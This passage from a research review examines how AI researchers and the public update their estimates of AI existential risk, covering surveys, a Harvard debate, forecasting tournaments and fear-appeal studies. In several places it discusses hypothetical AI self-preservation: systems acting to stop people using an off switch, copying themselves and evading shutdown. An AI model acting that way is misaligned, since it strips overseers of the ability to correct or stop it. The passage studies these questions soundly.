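He got the best response when he started with a technical problem. Researchers already know that neural networks are hard to interpret and can fail on unfamiliar inputs, so he would ask what might happen if a far more powerful system had the same weaknesses. Suggesting how the listener's own research could contribute also helped, as did sending a paper instead of a blog post. He eventually stopped trying to convert people, which he compared to a visit from someone selling a fake designer bag, and instead explained why some researchers worry.

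When Hobbhahn opened with extinction, it went badly. Listeners suspected that he wanted attention, or that he was using enormous stakes to make up for a tiny probability. He thought this reasonable. If someone told him that nuclear power plants would wipe out civilisation, he would be sceptical too, mostly because he couldn't think of a detailed mechanism. So part of what he calls a dislike of alarmism may be a dislike of conclusions given without reasoning. He also wrote that a moderate statement admitting that even experts are highly uncertain is clearly more persuasive than "We're all gonna die". Those two statements make different claims, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tone.

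A commenter whose poster mentioned catastrophic outcomes asked Hobbhahn whether it was alarmist. Hobbhahn explained that he objected only to *starting* with extinction, and that many conversations got there after half an hour. This is decent practical advice but weak evidence about the effect of order, since people who stayed for half an hour were probably interested already, and he didn't systematically test different openings on similar people. He found these conversations much easier than they had been three years earlier, and suggested that his pitch had improved, his status had risen, or AI had become capable enough for people to imagine the danger.

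Cotra's argument ranked near the bottom for liking and agreement in the pilot study, but Hobbhahn listed her account of how deep learning could go wrong among the explanations that usually worked well in conversation. The argument may have done better in person because listeners, unlike readers, could ask about a step that seemed implausible.

The people who took him seriously tended to believe that AI would soon transform the world. The few professors he met were more dismissive, perhaps because they had seen earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. Even people who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed what they worked on.

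### A controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent?

The idea that AI is only a tool reappears in Field's survey of 111 experts, published in February 2025. Field drew the survey's nine statements from objections in 42 transcripts of Gates's interviews. The answers tended to cluster into two views, which Field calls AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. People who expected future AIs to be "tools without their own goals or drives" were also more likely to think that we can always switch off a misbehaving AI and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control were more likely to want researchers to worry about catastrophe.

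These groups reflect correlations among answers, and respondents did not divide neatly into two camps. More than three-quarters (78% in the paper's abstract, 77% in its results) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to at least 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, a similar overlap to the one in the AI Impacts survey. The 78% is therefore not the share who expect a catastrophe or even think one likely.

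The statement about switching AIs off produced one of the sharpest disagreements. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.3, academics 2.9 and people in industry 2.7. Someone who thinks an off switch will always work has little reason to fear a misaligned system, however clever it becomes. But instrumental convergence implies that a capable system might act to stop people from using the switch. For some researchers, instrumental convergence is therefore a crux, a question whose answer would change their mind on the main dispute.

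Few of Field's respondents knew the term. According to the abstract, only 21% had "heard of" it, but that figure counts only those who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it.

### Does learning the arguments make people worried?

The respondents who knew least about alignment were also the least concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. Yampolskiy (2021) had argued in *AI Risk Skepticism* that many doubters seem completely unaware of the literature, and that knowing how to build AI does not make someone an expert in making it safe.

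If this is right, teaching the arguments should raise concern. But the same pattern would appear if worried people were more likely to look for the arguments, or if some third belief, such as expecting very capable AI soon, made people both more worried and more curious. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, which means that one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Field's sample also included about ten safety researchers, who know the vocabulary because of their job and probably chose the job because they were worried. Only about 23 people in the sample knew the term well or fairly well, so the safety researchers could account for a good part of the link.

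Gates's interviews give some support to the idea that explaining the argument for AI risk persuades researchers. Of the 55 people who accepted the claim that AI systems will fail to do what their designers intended when Gates explained it, 30 had never heard of AI alignment. People who had already heard of alignment were only slightly more likely to accept the claim, which is some evidence against the view that sceptics simply haven't read enough. One person who skimmed the written answers in the pilot study also had the impression that many participants knew the basic case but were not convinced by it.

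Whether researchers know a term is also a poor measure of whether they know the idea. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI, more than twice the share who knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Familiarity also depends on how a survey defines the topic. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an earlier survey of machine-learning researchers, defined AI safety broadly as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. Only 3% were not at all familiar with it, and 68% wanted the field to give it higher priority. An academic who knows few of the alignment community's terms may still know a lot about AI reliability under other names.

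The direct test would be to teach instrumental convergence to a random half of a group and compare the two halves. Field's randomly assigned readings came closest and barely changed anyone's views, but a passage that takes under five minutes to read teaches much less than studying a subject. The evidence so far suggests that a clear explanation can get many researchers to accept an argument as valid. Whether it also raises their estimate of the chance of catastrophe is much less certain, because a person can accept that AI systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and still expect engineers to fix the failures.

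### What leading researchers took seriously in 2025

By the summer of 2025, AI researchers were seriously considering the mathematician I. J. Good's proposal from the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a more capable successor. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about this possibility in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the premise that AI systems could improve themselves recursively.

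The researchers' most common concern, raised in 18 interviews, was that faster AI research would amplify every other danger. In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would develop faster than regulators and institutions could adapt. Six raised the danger that whoever automated research first could gain a lasting lead over everyone else, and six mentioned the loss of jobs or of human relevance. A person can accept all of these concerns without believing that a superintelligence would hate humanity or scheme against it.

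The argument also rested partly on things that researchers could measure. Seventeen interviewees described roughly the same path, from AI that helps with programming, through AI that handles parts of a research project, to AI that runs the whole cycle. Several pointed to work by METR, a non-profit that tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own. One company researcher thought that if METR's trend held, "you can put it on a calendar". A respondent to Field's earlier survey distrusted that kind of reasoning, complaining that the assigned reading extrapolated naively from a graph and that anyone with "a scientific brain" knows you cannot do that. Still, a trend gives people something specific to dispute, and Field and colleagues could ask their interviewees what evidence would change their minds. Twenty-two interviews included an answer.

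Company and academic researchers interpreted this evidence differently. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles, such as getting AI to come up with truly original ideas. Every company researcher said people at work regularly discussed these scenarios, and some said their leaders encouraged it. Speculation is professionally risky in universities, and one doctoral student feared being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

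Company researchers attributed their confidence to having watched, from inside the companies, as earlier objections failed. That experience could be evidence that academics lacked. But interviewees also noted that believers tend to leave academia for the companies, and that the companies need to impress investors. The interviews don't show how much each of these factors matters. Still, it is unlikely that a frightening message converted the company researchers, since they mostly described their own experience of fast progress and daily conversations with colleagues.

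The 20 out of 25 should not be taken to represent the whole profession. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, drawn largely from those who had written about self-improving AI, participants in related workshops and personal contacts. People with no interest in the topic had little reason to accept. The interviewers also raised the risk themselves, by asking how it compared with others. In University College London's 2024 survey, by contrast, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, and Karanam found that the share was about the same in academia and in industry. The two results are compatible if the important divide is between a few leading companies and everyone else, since most people who work on AI in industry, like those in academia, have never seen an unreleased frontier model.

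## Do people change their estimates after hearing or debating the case?

An hour-long event at Harvard in 2026 raised its audience's average estimate of existential risk from AI by about six percentage points, and newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Forecasters and experts who argued with one another for weeks or months in 2022 and 2023 hardly changed theirs.

### An hour at Harvard

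On 11 March 2026 Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk based on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spent about 13 minutes arguing that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience for another 13. Kestin had collected counterarguments from colleagues and from people in AI safety. For example, he asked whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because learning from human writing may make them better at interpreting human goals.

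Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compare attendees' answers to the same anonymous poll before and after the event. The main question was AI Impacts' direct question about extinction or severe disempowerment, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven bins (under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% or above 95%) rather than typing a number. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 of them.

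The averages use the midpoint of each person's bin, so "40–60%" counts as 50%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because the median can only land on a midpoint. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same bin, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

The less people had known about the arguments, the more they tended to move:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Mean change |
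|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares call the reversal among experts noteworthy but tentative, and suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments. But only two of the ten experts changed their estimates, both downward. If each had been equally likely to move up or down, there would have been a one in four chance that both moved down. The fact that none of the ten moved up is slightly more informative, but there would have been about an 8% chance of that even if the experts had been as easy to persuade as the people who knew "a great deal".

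People also counted as "experts" based on how much they said they had heard or read about the arguments, so these ten may not have worked on AI. Only eight of the 89 people were faculty or academic researchers in any subject.

### What else could have raised the audience's estimates?

A split of 29 to 6 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but Soares's arguments aren't the only possible cause. The study had no control group, and the attendees had just spent an hour with a speaker whose preferred answer was obvious. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that this may have created social pressure, and that anonymous polling reduces it without removing it.

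The reported likelihood ratio for the upward shift is 3,734 to 1, comparing the observed tendency to raise estimates with an even split between raising and lowering them. Politeness towards the speaker would produce the same shift, so the ratio does not help determine why people changed their estimates.

The audience was also unusual. These people had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate before Soares spoke was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. Another 40 people answered only the first poll. If people who disliked the talk were more likely to skip the second, the 89 who answered both would look more persuaded than the whole audience was. The only two people on the stage wrote the paper, and one of them earns part of his living from advocacy on its subject. They list self-selection and social pressure among the limitations,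 but not the missing control group or the speaker's role as an author.

The table is also hard to interpret because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just learned a lot might realise how little they had known and choose "a little", while those who had heard nothing new might choose "a great deal". Their answers would then partly reflect how much the event had affected them, and the pattern in the table could appear even if prior knowledge made no difference.

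Still, real learning would produce much the same pattern, because by Bayes' rule a good argument should move people who have not heard it but not those who have already taken it into account. Kestin and Soares add that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which they interpret as a sign of genuine updating. But a charming speaker with a weak argument could also raise both estimates and confidence. People with a little familiarity gained 0.8 points of confidence on a five-point scale, which is a lot for one hour on a question that divides people who have studied it for years. Nobody contacted the audience later to see whether the change lasted.

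### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried a much longer exposure in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people forecast threats from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other sources. About half were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events no more than two years away. The rest were experts on one of the threats or on existential risk in general.

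The tournament had four stages. Participants forecast first alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in teams that mixed the two, and finally after seeing the work of another mixed team. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants were rewarded for accurate forecasts and for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so anyone who knew something important about AI had a reason to share it. Because nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers also had participants predict one another's forecasts.

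The median AI expert ended up estimating a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster ended up at 0.38%. The median estimates for an AI catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a few years, were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were more pessimistic about other threats too, but the gap was widest for AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They argue that this would be puzzling if the participants had been carefully weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when the outcome is too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. As evidence,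 they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. The same people also overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

Strong believers misjudged others' views, which suggests that they had spent much of their time among people who agreed with them. Their forecasts were extreme for the long range but ordinary for the short range. This is weaker evidence of bias, because someone who thinks the danger will come only from systems far more capable than those of 2022 should expect a few fairly normal years followed by a serious risk.

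Another explanation was that the participants had not really debated AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suggested that many had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction, and that a couple of months spent discussing AI alongside a dozen other questions would not be enough. One participant complained that engagement within the teams had faded. Another, Peter McCluskey, admitted that after so long on LessWrong he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people could see recent AI progress as hype, and was unprepared to argue against that view.

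### Eight weeks with the other side

To answer these complaints, the institute ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call it an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The eleven "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put it above 10%.

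Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most of them questioned outside AI experts in three seminars. Everyone debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with an opponent. The pair summarised each other's position and looked for questions that might settle the dispute. Moderators intervened when an exchange became combative.

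The project defined an existential catastrophe more narrowly than AI Impacts had. It counted only human extinction or a collapse, to under a million people or a tiny economy, that lasted at least a million years. Permanent AI rule over a prosperous population of a billion would not count.

| Probability of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
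| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The two groups' median estimates moved slightly closer together, but the sceptics' mean fell, away from the concerned group's estimates. The concerned group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics' median. Five sceptics raised their estimates for substantive reasons and four lowered theirs.

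Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but their opponents' arguments do not seem to have been the main cause. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public responded to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. One had gone from 60% to 30%, partly because of a shift in public awareness that was "currently culminating in a public statement by most of the leading figures". This was very probably the extinction statement of 30 May 2023. So a pessimistic message can lower the estimate of someone who already accepts it, by making a protective response more likely. A fourth participant shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover", and so may have been no less worried than before.

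Lack of understanding doesn't explain the stalemate well. At the end of the project, each side listed the best arguments for both positions. The sceptics could explain instrumental convergence and the difficulty of alignment, and the concerned group could explain why killing every human is hard and why long chains of theoretical reasoning often fail. Rosenberg and colleagues concede that being able to summarise an argument may not mean understanding it deeply. Still, the participants spent 25 to 100 hours on the project, far more than most researchers will ever spend on the subject.

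### How much could a single fact close the gap?

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers might bring the two sides together where arguments had not. Most would have an answer by 2030, and the group chose 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for forecasts of about an hour.

For each question, a participant gave the probability that the event would happen, *P(C)*, and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it did, *P(U | C)*. The organisers already knew the participant's overall estimate, *P(U)*, so they could work out the remaining number from the rules of probability:

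P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U | not C)

Rosenberg and colleagues describe an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and if that happens she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%. If it does not, her estimate must fall to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) ÷ 0.65, or about 15.7%.

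The *value of information* measures how much Alice can expect to learn from the answer. An event that would greatly change her estimate but almost certainly won't happen therefore scores low. The scale is logarithmic, because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The answer would give Alice about 2% of the information she would get from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will occur, which makes the question a good crux by this project's standards.

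A second measure, the *value of discrimination*, is how much closer two opponents can expect their estimates to be once they know the answer to a question. The best question by this measure was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median pair of opponents on this question was a sceptic with the alias Blake, at 0.20%, and a concerned participant called Yael, at 22.9%.

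- If evaluators find these abilities, Blake goes to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, which widens the gap between them from 22.7 to about 30.3 points.
- If evaluators do not find them, Blake goes to 0.196% and Yael to 19.4%, which narrows the gap to about 19.2 points.

Blake thought there was a 15% chance of a positive finding, and Yael thought 31.5%. The method combines these into 22%. A simple weighted average of the two gaps is about 21.7 points, one point less than at the start. The project's logarithmic measure gives a reduction of 5.35%, so even the best question would be expected to leave about 95% of this pair's disagreement in place.

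Most of the expected agreement would come from evaluators not finding these abilities by 2030, which would make concerned people a little less worried. The median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if an evaluator did find them, but considered that only 1% likely. Anyone with a very low estimate has to consider a large increase unlikely, because today's estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%.

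These conditional forecasts were unstable, so they are an uncertain guide to what will change people's minds. One question asked about two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. Concerned participants' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe, if this happened, was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour on a version of it. They also often predicted that new AI policies would not change their estimates much, yet several of them became more optimistic because of policy during the same two months.

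### Why they still disagreed

The two sides disagreed less about whether AI will do terrible harm than about when it will. Both thought AI had about a 90% chance of outperforming people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The organisers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in human well-being.

| When one of the bad outcomes first happens | Concerned, median | Sceptics, median |
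|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns need not add up to 100%.)

The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median estimate was 2450. Sceptics expected slow progress in robotics, a long tail of jobs that still need people, and delays before companies adopt new technology. They also doubted that AI would develop goals that give it a reason to kill everyone. Someone with these views could think it absurd to warn of extinction within decades and still believe there is a 30% chance that AI will eventually do enormous damage. Several sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

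Rosenberg and colleagues found that a disagreement about how to reason underlay the two groups' forecasts. The sceptics thought many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and multiplied the probabilities of those steps to get a small number. The concerned group instead multiplied the probabilities of the many things they thought would have to go right for humanity to survive alongside a much more intelligent species. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would remain safe.

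The same news can move people's estimates in opposite directions. Across both groups, ten participants would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, because that would show how powerful AI had become. Eight would lower theirs, mostly because such growth would suggest that people could control powerful AI well enough to profit from it.

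The two groups also trusted different people. The question each group found most informative for 2030 was whether people like themselves would have changed their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were probably treating a respected peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, though they could not rule out simple conformity.

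Some long debates do change participants' beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of responses from scholars who had worked with their academic opponents described a change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. These scholars were often testing theories in joint studies and could see the results, whereas the forecasters had only each other's arguments about an event up to 77 years away.

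### How the early forecasts have fared

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers, and both groups badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% probability and domain experts 8.6%. Across this question and three others about standard language-model tests, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

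The experts' success on these four questions does not show that they are right about extinction. One fact, that language models improved faster than expected, decided all four, so together they are much weaker evidence than four independent successes. Across all 38 settled questions, on subjects including climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters also failed to beat simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would change. The institute found no meaningful correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimate of existential risk.

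Researchers surprised by something like the Olympiad result can admit they were wrong about how quickly AI will advance without changing their estimate of the danger. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematics problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it did not. The median concerned participant gave a slightly lower chance if AI solved them than if it did not.

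### What experts forecast in 2026

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Its members knew of the public warnings, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of their forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were saying about imminent superintelligence. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that both the experts and the superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact over about nine months.

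In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophes in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gives the median expert's probability of such an AI-related catastrophe in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

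| AI-related catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A message that convinced an expert to expect rapid rather than slow progress might therefore multiply their estimate by five without mentioning danger. This is consistent with the weak effect of mathematics problems in 2023, since the rapid scenario involves far more change than any single achievement. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that fast progress is riskier because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

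Most experts and superforecasters expected AI to cause a disaster short of extinction. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. In 2022, superforecasters had been much less worried than experts about extinction, but they were slightly more pessimistic than experts about harm on this smaller scale.

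AI experts' estimates of the risk of global catastrophe were not obviously higher in 2026 than in 2022, despite four years of fast progress and public warnings. Experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance by 2100, and the 2026 panel gave 2% or 10%, depending on the scenario. But the two groups contained different people, and the 2026 estimates were based on an assumption about progress, so we can't tell from this comparison whether any individual had become less worried.

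### Randomised experiments on the public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present problems such as bias. Unlike the studies above, their three online experiments assigned people at random to see different messages. The 10,800 participants, all members of the public, saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

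In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more throughout. Because the headlines were assigned at random, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Harvard study.

The headline experiments tested only members of the public, and measured their concern rather than their probability estimates. The headlines also differed in subject as well as tone, so the experiments cannot show whether an alarming version of a claim has more effect than a calm version of the same claim. AI researchers would probably react less, since they know more about AI and many have heard the arguments before. The Harvard results support this, but too weakly to settle it.

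No published experiment appears to have randomly given AI researchers alarming or calm versions of the same facts and compared their estimates. Field's randomly assigned readings came closest, but they differed in more than tone. A proper test would not be especially difficult, because AI Impacts already randomly assigns thousands of researchers to different versions of a question and could show each group a different short paragraph first.

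## What does alarm do to belief and action?

Without an experiment on AI researchers, the closest substitute is a large body of research on the public. Psychologists have studied frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns. On average, these messages make people somewhat more willing to follow the advice that comes with them, particularly if the advice looks workable. It is less clear whether they also make people think the danger is more likely, because most studies measured attitudes, intentions and behaviour rather than probability estimates.

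### First the threat, then the remedy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change belief or behaviour by stressing a threat. Early experiments gave inconsistent results. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists three defensive reactions that the psychologists Janis and Feshbach identified in 1953: people stopped paying attention, turned against the person delivering the message, or avoided the subject by forgetting it or playing down the danger. In many other studies, messages that frightened people more also persuaded them more. The communication scholar Kim Witte tried to explain both results in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) with a theory called the extended parallel process model.

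In *Fear Appeals*, Worthington (2021) illustrates the model with a university poster that warns of icy pavements and recommends ice cleats. A reader of the poster makes up to two judgements.

1. **The threat.** The reader considers how bad a fall would be (*severity*) and how likely they are to have one (*susceptibility*). A student in Florida may agree that falls can kill and still ignore the poster.
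2. **The remedy.** A reader who is worried then considers whether cleats prevent falls (*response efficacy*) and whether they could find, afford and use them (*self-efficacy*).

Readers who think a remedy works and that they can carry it out will probably act to reduce the danger. Frightened readers who see no workable remedy will instead try to reduce their fear by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or resenting whoever brought it up.

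A machine-learning researcher who thinks human-level AI is a century away will not feel personally threatened by a description of extinction, however vivid. A researcher who expects such AI within ten years may feel threatened and go on to ask whether alignment research works and whether they could contribute to it. If the warning also claims that nothing will work, Witte's model predicts that this researcher will avoid the subject or deny the threat rather than work on the problem.

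In the model, disbelieving a warning and believing it but doing nothing both count as rejecting the message. They differ greatly, however, in what the researcher believes. The lack of a remedy is not evidence that a danger is small, and if anything it makes a catastrophe more likely. So if warnings that offer no hope lead researchers to lower their estimates of the risk, emotion is pushing their beliefs in the wrong direction.

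### What 248 samples found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who saw the more frightening message ended up closer to its recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group. If the message had no effect, that figure would be 50%.

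| Type of message | Samples | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 248 | 0.29 |
| Includes a statement that the remedy works or that the reader can manage it | 92 | 0.43 |
| No such statement | 154 | 0.21 |
| Recommends a one-off action, such as a vaccination | 82 | 0.43 |
| Recommends a repeated action, such as exercise | 166 | 0.21 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | 21 | −0.05 |
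| Mentions death and recommends giving up something that supports self-esteem | 18 | −0.11 |

These results support only part of Witte's model. Frightening messages had about twice the effect when they included reassurance about the remedy, but they still worked without it. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which such messages reliably backfired. Making a moderately frightening message more frightening did not increase its effect on average, although few samples tested this.

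The messages in the last row are the most similar to telling AI researchers that their life's work could kill everyone. They discouraged people from doing something they took pride in, such as tanning. The estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be modestly positive or clearly negative. When messages mentioned death but recommended something that could raise self-esteem, the effect was 0.39. Tannenbaum and colleagues did not count the two effects as really different, because the margins of error overlap slightly.

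These averages also don't isolate the effect of framing. Tannenbaum and colleagues illustrate high and low severity with two messages about breast cancer. The frightening one told women that many patients die, while the milder one told them that early detection makes a cure possible in a number of cases. The messages differ in facts as well as tone. Researchers measured how afraid people felt in only 71 of the samples, so for most samples nobody knows whether fear was responsible.

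Scholars still disagree about how useful fear is. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021) describes critics who believe fear appeals trigger defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. A review of 54 articles, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024), found that fear affected attitudes more than intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

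### Doom and gloom in 63 countries

Climate change is a better comparison than tetanus in some ways, because the danger is global and no individual can remove it. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They assigned each participant at random to one of the interventions or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One intervention used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change to provoke negative emotions. It had quite different effects on different outcomes:

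- **Belief.** The gloomy message was not the best way to strengthen belief in climate change. Making the problem feel closer to home worked best, and even that raised belief by only 2.3 points on a 100-point scale.
- **Policy support.** Among people whose initial belief was low to moderate, the gloomy message appeared to backfire and reduce support for climate policies.
- **Sharing.** The gloomy message increased willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other intervention.
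- **Effort.** Participants could do up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and the research team paid for a real tree for each page. People who had seen the gloomy message appeared to do fewer pages than the control group.

Sharing also increased among people who mostly did not believe in climate change. If alarm about AI works the same way, a warning could spread widely among researchers without persuading many of them, so the number who repeat it would be a poor guide to the number who believe it.

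The interventions that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, so participants may have run out of patience. Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggest that a vivid account of the danger could have made planting a few trees seem futile, which would fit Witte's model. The small effects on belief are hard to interpret too, because average belief was already about 86 out of 100 and had little room to rise.

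In a linked study, academics and members of the public tried to predict the American results. The academics predicted the effects on belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting. This is a reason not to be very sure how a warning about AI should sound.

### Why AI researchers may react differently

Health campaigns usually concern dangers that their audience already accepts. Few smokers dispute that smoking causes cancer, so a campaigner mostly has to get them to act. Many AI researchers, however, doubt that the danger they are warned about exists. AI researchers also disagree about whether any current method would make a superhuman system safe, whereas doctors can recommend vaccines that work.

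The audiences also differ. In 145 of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues combined, the participants were university students, few of whom were probably experts on the danger. Experts have heard many of the arguments before and may interpret emotion differently. Machine-learning researchers in Gates and Burns's pilot study disliked a focus on fears, and some may take a frightening passage to mean that the author has no data.

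Fear appeals have less effect on repeated actions than on one-off ones, such as getting vaccinated. Acting on a warning about AI can also take far more effort than a vaccination. A machine-learning researcher who accepts the warning may feel obliged to change research topic, leave a well-paid job or argue with colleagues for years. Even a researcher who finds it convincing may therefore do very little about it.

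Experts have emotions too, but for someone who helped build modern AI, the most frightening thought may be that a catastrophe would be partly their own fault.

### Bengio's account of looking the other way

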